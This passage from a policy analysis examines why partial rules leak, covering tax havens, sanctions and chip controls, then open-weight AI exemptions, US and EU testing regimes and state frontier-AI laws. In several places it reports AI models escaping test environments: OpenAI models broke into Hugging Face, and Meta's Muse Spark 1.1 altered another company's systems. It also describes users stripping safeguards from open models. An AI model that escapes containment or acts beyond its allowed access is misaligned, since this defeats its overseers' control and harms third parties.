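| Export controls on AI chips | Foreign resellers; firms renting chips abroad | Delay | Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Smuggled and rented chips, roughly 37% of the shortfall | Chinese computing power perhaps a third or more lower |

Six questions explain most of these differences, and a government can ask them about any partial rule.

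### What kind of aim does the rule have?

The distinction between aggregate and weakest-link aims goes back to Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Denmark is the clearest case of a leaky rule that still served an aggregate aim well. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the 70% fall in the offshore tax gap. Danes brought home about 40% of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden and began declaring another 20%. The tax authority can now see the last 10% but would need audits to tax it, so the fall so far is nearer 60%. The wealth that is still hidden does not reduce the tax Denmark collects on the rest. Later studies of France, South Africa and Colombia also found large improvements in compliance, so the result does not seem peculiar to Denmark.

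Stopping money laundering is closer to a weakest-link aim. A thief needs only one exchange that asks no questions, so ten well-run exchanges may make little difference. The chip controls fall somewhere in between. They can leave China with far less total computing power and still fail to stop one developer from gathering enough chips for a strong model. They do better at gaining time, a more modest aim.

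If a government's aim is to gather information, it wants people to keep using the service it watches. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how a state with power over a company at the centre of a network, such as SWIFT, can collect the information that passes through the company or cut others off from the network. Cutting people off can reduce the information the state collects, because they take their business elsewhere. Western insurers know much less about tankers that have joined the shadow fleet, and bans on crypto exchanges have the same drawback.

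### Do uncovered actors need something that covered actors control?

In 2009, a tax haven that refused to sign treaties with France lost nothing it needed and gained deposits. A foreign bank that refused to report its American clients under FATCA faced a 30% tax on income from its American investments. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) formalizes the condition that a foreign firm or government gives in only if it would lose less by complying than by losing access.

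FinCEN's property orders relied on a much weaker bottleneck, because cash buyers can do without title insurance. Even when a bottleneck is strong, a government needs the legal power to use it. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could make internet companies hand over information about foreigners but had no domestic institutions that could make them cut other countries off, although it could do both in finance.

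A backstop like the one in the global minimum tax removes the profit from staying out, but it needs enough participants to begin with, because one small country's threat would persuade few others to join. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) studied a similar idea, tying trade to cooperation on problems such as climate change. They concluded that this is at best a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

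### How long would a substitute take?

The oil price cap is the best evidence that a bottleneck may not last. Before the cap, more than 80% of Russia's seaborne oil exports used Western services, which seemed to give the West overwhelming control.

A share of 80% is weaker than it sounds. In the standard model of substitution that Clayton and colleagues use, a buyer who loses a supplier pays more for the input by this factor:

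**cost multiplier = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))**

Here s is the supplier's share of the buyer's spending on the input, and σ measures how easily the buyer can switch between suppliers. If σ is 3 (an invented value), losing a supplier with a 95% share multiplies the cost by about 4.5. The multiplier is about 2.6 at an 85% share and 1.4 at 50%. A supplier therefore loses more power when its share falls from 95% to 85% than when it falls from 85% to 50%.

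How long an alternative takes to build depends on what it is. Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network. Tankers fit that description. A new payment system is of little use until its operator has persuaded many banks to join. A Chinese chip is useful to its first buyer, but making good chips takes years of practice and requires machines that China cannot yet buy or copy.

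Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, argue that even America's financial power over Russia had weakened by 2022. After invading Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which they think helped blunt the later sanctions. The Turkish and Chinese banks that became cautious in 2024 still had dollar accounts to lose.

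Using a bottleneck also gives others a reason to replace it. Clayton and colleagues found from company statements that Chinese firms responded to the chip controls by spending more on research. They advise powerful countries to commit to using such pressure sparingly. This advice makes sense for a government that wants to keep its leverage for decades, but one that needs a three-year delay may do better to use the bottleneck while it has it.

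### How cheaply can the activity move?

The tax treaties leaked much more than the property orders, probably in part because a French saver could move money from Zurich to Singapore with a few instructions to a bank, while someone buying a house in Miami usually wants one in that city.

Research on policing supports the point that leakage is not automatic. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies of police forces that concentrated on a few high-crime places, such as street corners. On average, crime was also more likely to fall than rise in the surrounding streets, where critics had expected it to move, although a few recent studies found some displacement. Crime often depends on features of a place that offenders cannot take with them, such as an abandoned building near a busy road.

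If leakage comes from gaps, widening the rule should always help, and evidence from climate policy partly supports this. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) combined 25 modelling studies of schemes that make companies in some countries pay for their carbon emissions. The average predicted leakage rate was 27%, with estimates from −8% to 90%. The predicted rate was about 5 percentage points lower for every additional 10% of the world's emissions that a scheme covered. In one model, leakage from trade fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's scheme.

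Tax havens behaved differently because the last holdout can gain so much. A steelworks outside a carbon scheme can increase output only until it reaches capacity, but one haven can accept almost everyone's deposits. Countries can also become havens in response to demand. Laffitte (2024), in *The Market for Tax Havens*, traced the laws of 48 havens over the 20th century and found that rising demand for offshore services led countries to become havens, which raised their income per head. So closing half the havens makes it more attractive to open another.

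Which actors join, and in what order, therefore matters as much as how many join. Elsayyad and Konrad calculated that governments that must approach havens one by one would pay less overall if they began with the largest. The 2009 agreements mostly involved smaller havens.

Exempting some actors can help a rule spread. Haufler and Kato (2024), in *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only*, note that the tax's size threshold lets a country tax large and small firms at different rates. A haven can collect 15% from large multinationals and still attract smaller firms with a lower rate, which probably made havens more willing to join.

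### Do covered actors comply, and does anyone check?

The property orders leaked little because most of the buyers they covered seem to have ignored them. The oil price cap relied on price statements that insurers could not check.

Formal compliance can hide a weak standard. By November 2011, according to Johannesen and Zucman, the OECD's reviewers had judged 68% of the new tax treaties compliant with its standard and only 13% non-compliant. The treaties still did little, because the standard required so little.

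The Common Reporting Standard demands much more, but enforcement is still its weak point. Boas and colleagues estimate that tax evasion on offshore income is still about ten times as high as on other income that third parties report to the authorities. Denmark can inspect a bank in Copenhagen but not one in Singapore, and Singapore gains no revenue by inspecting it on Denmark's behalf. Reviewers rated 36% of 101 participating jurisdictions as non-compliant or only partly compliant.

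FATCA and the threat to foreign banks worked better in this respect because the government that wanted compliance could itself punish firms that didn't comply. When another government has to do the checking, it needs its own reason to do it. Tax havens, for example, willingly collect the minimum tax because they keep the money.

### Will the government keep the rule?

Several of these rules lost force because the governments behind them backed down. The United States won an exemption from the minimum tax for its companies, waived new sanctions on Russia, and allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again soon after blocking them. A court ended the rule on nationwide property reports.

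Governments tend to retreat when a rule hurts their own voters or companies, or when the other side can hit back. Blocking payments for Russian oil would have raised American petrol prices. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, rival powers now control bottlenecks of their own. China, which dominates the supply of rare-earth metals, restricted their export in April 2025. Washington allowed H20 sales again that July, probably in part to ease that pressure.

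People act on their expectations about a rule before it takes effect. Danes began bringing money home from tax havens in 2013, when governments announced the Common Reporting Standard, four years before the first reports arrived. Banks in Turkey and China refused Russian payments before the United States had punished any of them. If people expect a waiver, a government loses this early compliance, and firms have less reason to spend money on complying.

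### How far to trust the evidence

Researchers cannot count hidden money or smuggled chips, so they estimate them from deposits, trade statistics and ship movements. A poor proxy can be badly misleading. For example, the supposed 66% fall in cash purchases of homes came largely from blank entries in a database.

Some of the reported successes may make these rules look better than they are, because agencies often judge their own rules, and a country that gives researchers detailed tax records, as Denmark did, probably also uses those records well. Low leakage can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues found that studies of what carbon schemes actually did gave more mixed results than the models. Grubb, Jordan and colleagues, in *Carbon leakage, consumption, and trade*, report no evidence of leakage from climate policies, but partly because governments had shielded the industries most likely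 to move.

Sanctions data also have the opposite bias, because they miss threats that work so well they are never carried out. Clayton and colleagues tried to fill this gap by using language models to analyse what companies told investors about foreign pressure. Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less technology to China. This is useful evidence, though few executives would tell investors that they were breaking the rules.

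The table's eight cases are also too few to show how much each question matters, especially as the United States shaped most of them. The questions are more useful for finding where a rule is likely to fail than for predicting how much it will achieve.

### When the regulated thing can be copied

Money and goods leak in units. When a saver moves $1 million to Singapore, it is no longer in Zurich, and a smuggler who wants to deliver 1,000 chips has to obtain 1,000 chips. A rule that fails to stop a third of the units therefore still controls the rest. AI model weights, by contrast, are a file that can be copied while the original owner keeps it, so the first person to publish them can supply everyone.

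Pirated films are a closer comparison. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied British court orders that made internet providers block piracy websites. Blocking The Pirate Bay, the dominant site, in 2012 did not increase the use of legal services. Its users went to other piracy sites or to virtual private networks, which can get round a block. When providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, piracy fell, and affected users' visits to legal subscription sites rose by 7% to 12%. The films were still available, but finding them took more time and skill.

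So a partial rule can reduce the use of something that anyone can copy, if it covers enough of the easy ways to get it. But the studies followed users for only a few months, and some may have gone back to piracy later, as TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* points out. Film companies also gain from each viewer who pays, so blocking can help them without stopping all piracy. Inconvenience would do much less against a determined attacker who needs to find only one copy of a dangerous model.

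The comparison with money and goods works better for the hardware that very large models need, because nobody can copy hardware for free. For these models, the questions about bottlenecks, substitutes and checking apply to the computers and the companies that own them. For a model small enough to run on a laptop, those questions apply mainly before its developer publishes the weights.

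## AI rules that exempt open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them. Some people conclude that the law should regulate such developers lightly, because they can't control what others do with the model. Others conclude that someone should test the model before its developer decides whether to publish it.

The United States and the European Union both regulate open-weight models more lightly than closed ones. The American exemption reportedly covers even the most capable open models, while the European one excludes models that the law presumes to be seriously dangerous.

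### The American testing framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies to design a classified process for deciding which AI models are "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government up to 30 days' access before release so officials can test the models' hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

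The details are in a separate, secret framework. The White House said on 3 August that it had met its deadline for the framework but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed it to AI companies the next day, and the public knows about its contents only through people familiar with those meetings.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define either of the last two terms. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that the model must be American and that the capabilities are in cybersecurity and hacking. Dahlkamp and colleagues heard about the exemption for open-weight models from three people. The framework also reportedly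 includes an instruction not to interpret it as restricting open models after their release.

The exemption may not have lasted. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models. Nine days later, the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier capability, according to a WIRED report summarised in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and in early November it was refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Developers of open models therefore have no public text to consult, and in August some were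 unsure whether they could submit a model at all (Fortune, 2026).

### Relief under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties but must still meet the other two.

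None of this relief applies to a model with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and the European Commission can also designate other models. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

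The exemption also depends on the licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement for certain uses. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence that requires large companies to get a separate agreement before reselling access to the model. Kimi K3's licence would therefore probably disqualify it, and its training computation very likely would too.

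The Act also exempts some finished AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, if their makers release them under open-source licences. In *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, Kazeeva (2026) argues that the Act does not define such systems precisely, which encourages companies to offer "openish" ones. Kazeeva also argues that the Act's exemptions are very limited.

| | American framework | EU AI Act |
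|---|---|---|
| Text | Order published, framework secret | Published law |
| What it asks of closed models | Voluntary tests before release | Four basic duties, and more for systemic risk |
| What open models escape | The tests, as reported in August | Documentation and information for other firms |
| Treatment of the most capable open models | Exempt in August, with a change under discussion | No relief |

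### The case for exempting open models

The framework followed a campaign by the technology industry. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter, and more than 270 had signed it by 3 August. The letter, published in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open models let startups, universities and hospitals build on advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying the highest prices. It also argues that customers can keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, which strengthens competition among AI companies, cloud providers and chipmakers.

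The letter also argues that open models help security, because defenders need models about as capable as those attackers will use, and outside researchers can find more flaws in a model they can examine. An incident that month gave this argument some support. During an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open models. Hugging Face said it used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack because the leading American closed models refused to process the attack data.

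The signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Supporters of lighter rules conclude from this that the law shouldn't make developers police what strangers do with their models. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) states the general principle that an actor's duties should match its knowledge and control.

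Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Meta publishes open models. Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with open ones, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban, but he rejected the claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

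Leakage is another argument for the exemption. An essay in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. This is plausible, because a university in Nairobi can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one. But this is an argument against a ban, and a 30-day wait for a test would give that university much less reason to switch.

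### The case for testing them

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that they should not be exempt from tests, because a model's danger doesn't depend on whether its developer plans to publish it. Kimi K3 also reportedly escaped from a test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

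Opponents reply that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes, so the model that criminals use will not be the one that passed the tests. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models. This answer is weak, because the developer of a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off customers who misuse it.

Tests of an open-weight model are more informative if testers first remove its safeguards. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) that this version did not match the company's closed o3 model, and OpenAI published the weights. Such a test measures what a skilled attacker could later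 do with the model, but it is useful only before release, while the developer can still keep the weights private.

Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it, which is a good reason to exempt them from monitoring users and an equally good reason to test the model before release. The industry letter is compatible with both policies, since it opposes "premature restrictions" and praises rigorous evaluation.

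The practical requirements of a test could still be a burden. Axios reports that during the American review a company would have to store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. OpenAI can meet these requirements more easily than a small laboratory whose contributors work from several countries. An exemption may also put open developers at a disadvantage. Fortune reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models because the government appears to have approved them.

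### Effects on what companies release

Companies can respond to an exemption by changing what they publish. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses this response. In its economic model, one company builds a general-purpose AI model and decides how openly to release it, and another adapts it for a specialised job. A regulator decides how open an AI model must be to qualify for the exemption and sets the penalty for models that are less open than that.

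Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with the rules would cost a developer $5 million, while publishing its model's weights to qualify for the exemption would cost it $3 million in lost sales. The developer saves $2 million by publishing. If the exemption also requires releasing the training data, and that would cost another $4 million, the developer will keep the model closed and comply. But if the model is so good that publishing the weights would lose $300 million in sales, the developer will keep it closed with or without the data requirement.

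Qiu and colleagues likewise find that the model's initial performance determines whether a higher penalty or a stricter definition of openness will change the release decision. Their paper is theoretical, so it can't show how many real developers would respond. But it suggests that the American exemption will lead few companies to publish their best models, since the tests are voluntary and cost little compared with the sales those companies would lose.

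A company may still publish a model's weights for its own reasons and escape the tests as a result. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy objects that this would exempt the new model from review.

California has tried to fit duties to what open-source developers can do. A 2025 law required operating system providers to ask users' ages when they set up an account and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, often without any central accounts. According to Slater, legislators then revised the definition of "operating system provider" to exclude anyone who distributes software under a licence to copy, redistribute and modify it, which leaves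 the duty with companies that can carry it out.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of AI image, video and audio generators to put hidden marks in what the generators produce, and to revoke the licence of anyone who removes the marking feature. GitHub, a code-sharing company owned by Microsoft, asked for amendments along with Hugging Face, Mozilla and another developer, because open-source licences are normally irrevocable. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, replied that the companies were deliberately misreading those licences and that the best-known ones already allow for such laws. Even if the charity is right, a developer cannot enforce a revocation against someone it can't identify.

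### How far open models trail closed ones

The case for testing only closed models depends partly on how far ahead of open models they are. To measure the gap, researchers usually give an open model a set of tasks, find the earliest closed model that did equally well, and count the months between the two releases.

The measured gap between open-weight and leading models depends on the tasks tested. Epoch AI put it at about a year in late 2024 and at about three months in October 2025, using a general index of ability. The AI Security Institute's more recent figure of four to seven months covers only hacking. Developers sometimes train their models to do well on popular public tests, which can make a model look closer to the leaders than it is in ordinary use. Comparing release dates also understates how far open models trail the most capable models, because the leading laboratories have stronger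 models they have not released.

The gap can also change faster than researchers can measure it. Kimi K3 was about three points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's index in July. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was as close in October but much further behind by December. These distances are only roughly comparable, because K3.1 Pro scored lower than K3, which suggests that Artificial Analysis made its index harder in between.

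If open models reliably trail closed ones, a government can get early warning about both by testing only closed models. For example, if officials find a new hacking skill in a closed model 30 days before its release, and open models acquire it four to seven months after the release, officials have about five to eight months' notice before open models have the skill. But an open model can overtake the leading closed ones, as K3.1 Pro briefly did. If an open model acquired a dangerous skill first, a country that tests only closed models would get no warning.

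Open developers may also be closing the gap by distilling closed models, which means training their own models on the closed models' output. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make K3. Moonshot denied it, and several researchers doubted that there had been enough time to do so. If distillation on that scale works, open competitors can acquire some of what a company learned from building a closed model as soon as customers can use the model.

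### Whether safeguards last

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that users of an open model can undo this with further training. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to start a pandemic, and it answered. His demonstration does not show whether the answer would have helped anyone.

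A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, far more than it takes to defeat ordinary safeguards, and they performed normally on other subjects. But they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, and an attacker with more data and computing power might teach them more.

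This method suits specialised knowledge that is useful to few people. It works less well for hacking, because a model that can repair software has to understand how the software fails.

### Models that a government can withdraw

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even inside the United States, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

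The two models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order was clumsy, and the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called it "chaotic". But it worked in the narrow sense that one letter to one company stopped everyone from using a model.

Moonshot could not recall Kimi K3 after publishing its weights on 27 July, as a download of about 1.56 terabytes. Even if the company had agreed to take the files down, every existing copy would still work. American export rules have also generally not applied to published information. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that a January 2025 rule from the Biden administration controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but excluded published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

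### Lessons from encryption

The United States has tried before to control software that anyone could copy. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a munition. Only weakened versions were easy to export. Netscape, for example, offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, and in 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

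US export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which the rules allowed them to export, and volunteers in Europe could scan a later version and rebuild the program. By 1999 a team at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

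Export controls on encryption did affect ordinary users, who mostly kept whatever their browser came with. For several years this helped intelligence agencies that wanted to read a great deal of foreign traffic, but it helped little against a careful spy, who could download PGP. The controls also weakened security at home. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened encryption, so attackers could trick browsers into using it.

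Frontier AI models are easier to control than encryption software was, until someone publishes their weights. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but building a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a large budget, so a government can much more easily limit who builds one.

Courts may also limit what the American government can do. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was speech and the licensing rules for it violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

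### Hosting sites

Most people get open models from a few websites or through cloud companies, and governments can regulate both. MacCarthy argues that if an open model failed its tests, the government could order Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft not to offer it. The model would still exist, but ordinary companies would avoid it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes most controls on open models, agrees that the firms that provide access are often in the best position to act.

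The Trump administration considered something similar in 2025. A draft order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A company that faced unlimited liability would probably stop hosting the models, so such a rule could amount to a ban.

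If only one site refuses to host a model, users can upload it to another. In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai removed image-making models designed to imitate real people, which users had often used to make sexual images. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) that users had then uploaded thousands of the removed models to Hugging Face. Similarly, in the British piracy cases, blocking one site did little, while blocking 53 reduced piracy.

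Hosting rules will probably work best for very large models, which most people can use only through a cloud company. People can run a smaller model on a laptop without going through a company, much as they can hold crypto in their own wallet. Smaller models also keep improving, so a capability that requires rented servers this year may not in a few years.

### DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can help block biological weapons without relying on AI companies. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus with a model's help would in most cases still need to buy DNA from one of them. The company can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and refuse the sale. This check works the same way whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

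Screening of DNA orders is incomplete too. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary industry group, have agreed to screen orders and say they account for about 80% of the world's capacity. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies as a test, and 36 sent them. As with the title insurers in FinCEN's property orders, almost every buyer had to deal with one of these companies, but the check was poor.

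Better software can reduce some of the risk from open-weight models. Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening programs missed many of them. They worked with the programs' makers for months on a fix before publishing the result in *Science* in 2025. The improved programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

The missing 20% of capacity matters more than its size suggests, because a determined buyer needs only one careless supplier. In 2024 the American government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen orders, but the policy did not bind private buyers, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise it. A law that covered every supplier in the main producing countries would reduce biological risks from open models more than any rule on the models after their release.

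### What a delay can achieve

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why dangerous abilities spread even without leaks or open releases. Chips and training methods improve, so the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls. If that cost fell by two-thirds a year, a model that costs $100 million now would cost about $33 million in a year, $11 million in two and less than $4 million in three. Many more developers could afford it by then. Developers that still spend $100 million would have much better models, so they would usually discover new abilities first.

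In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between an AI ability first appearing and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments should use this time to prepare, because trying to keep an ability from everyone forever would require increasingly intrusive controls as the computing power needed for it falls.

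Open-weight releases shorten the time it takes for the capabilities of leading models to reach everyone else. If a company publishes a model comparable to the best closed ones a few months after they come out, others don't have to wait for training to become cheap. Requiring developers to test open models before release could lengthen that time again, if the requirement applied to all developers with comparable models.

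Delay helps most where defenders can make a lasting repair. If a closed model can find flaws in widely used software, the model's developer can report them, and an open model that gains the same ability six months later will find fewer. But this depends on software makers issuing repairs and users installing them. Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to hit more than 200,000 computers, mostly ones whose owners had not installed the update. For hospitals and factories that update their systems once a year, a delay of four to seven months may be too short.

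The buffer of a few months helps less against biological threats, because developing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes longer. It could be long enough to tighten DNA screening if governments had the law ready and only needed to enforce it.

Defenders can do little to prepare for some other harms. No software update protects a schoolgirl from a classmate who makes fake nude pictures of her, so delaying the release of models that can make them only postpones the harm. But the classmate will probably use whichever app or website is easiest to find, so rules that make hosting sites, app stores and payment companies refuse such tools can prevent many cases, even if determined users can still get the models.

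## AI rules that exempt small developers, modified models and in-house use

Exemptions for open-weight models depend on how a developer releases a model. Lawmakers also exempt developers who use less computation to train their models, earn little, only modify someone else's model, or keep a model for their own use. These exemptions spare thousands of firms from rules they could hardly afford to follow, but they also spare some that could do a great deal of damage.

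### Who the laws cover

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

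New York's amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), and Illinois's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), copy California's compute threshold for frontier developers and its revenue test for large ones.

The EU AI Act has no revenue test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of training.

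| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for systemic risk |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", for systemic risk |
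| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| When someone who modifies a model is covered | Own computation above 10²⁶ | Own computation above 10²⁶ | Own computation above 10²⁶ | Own computation above a third of the original's |

A company that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue test has few duties in the three states. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. It does not have to write a safety plan or, in Illinois, hire an auditor. The main fines in New York and Illinois, of up to $1 million for a first violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer could skip the short report without risking those fines.

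OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta almost certainly pass both American tests. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists these four and the French company Mistral among the makers of models that the EU rules cover.

Some well-funded companies could escape the heavier American duties because the laws count revenue and not investors' money. Safe Superintelligence, which a co-founder of OpenAI started in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling a product. A company in that position could train a model as large as Google's and owe only the lighter duties.

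New York's original act would have covered such a company. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. It also covered smaller models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The amended act dropped both provisions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the legislature cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which brought the law closer to California's.

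Nobody has an exact count of covered models, because many developers do not publish how much computation they used. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's lower threshold for basic duties covers many more. When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ operations and another 126 that might exceed that level, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

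### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, while Reuters lists SpaceX in place of xAI. The companies promised several layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and supervision by their boards.

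*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later.

Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but did not sign. These are important omissions because both companies train their own models and rent computing power to other developers.

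Naming the companies avoids disputes over who has passed a threshold, but a developer that becomes important next year stays outside the Accord until it chooses to sign. The state laws would cover that developer automatically. The White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force. For now, signatories that break it do not face a fine, but they risk their reputations and the government's goodwill.

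### The argument for leaving out small developers

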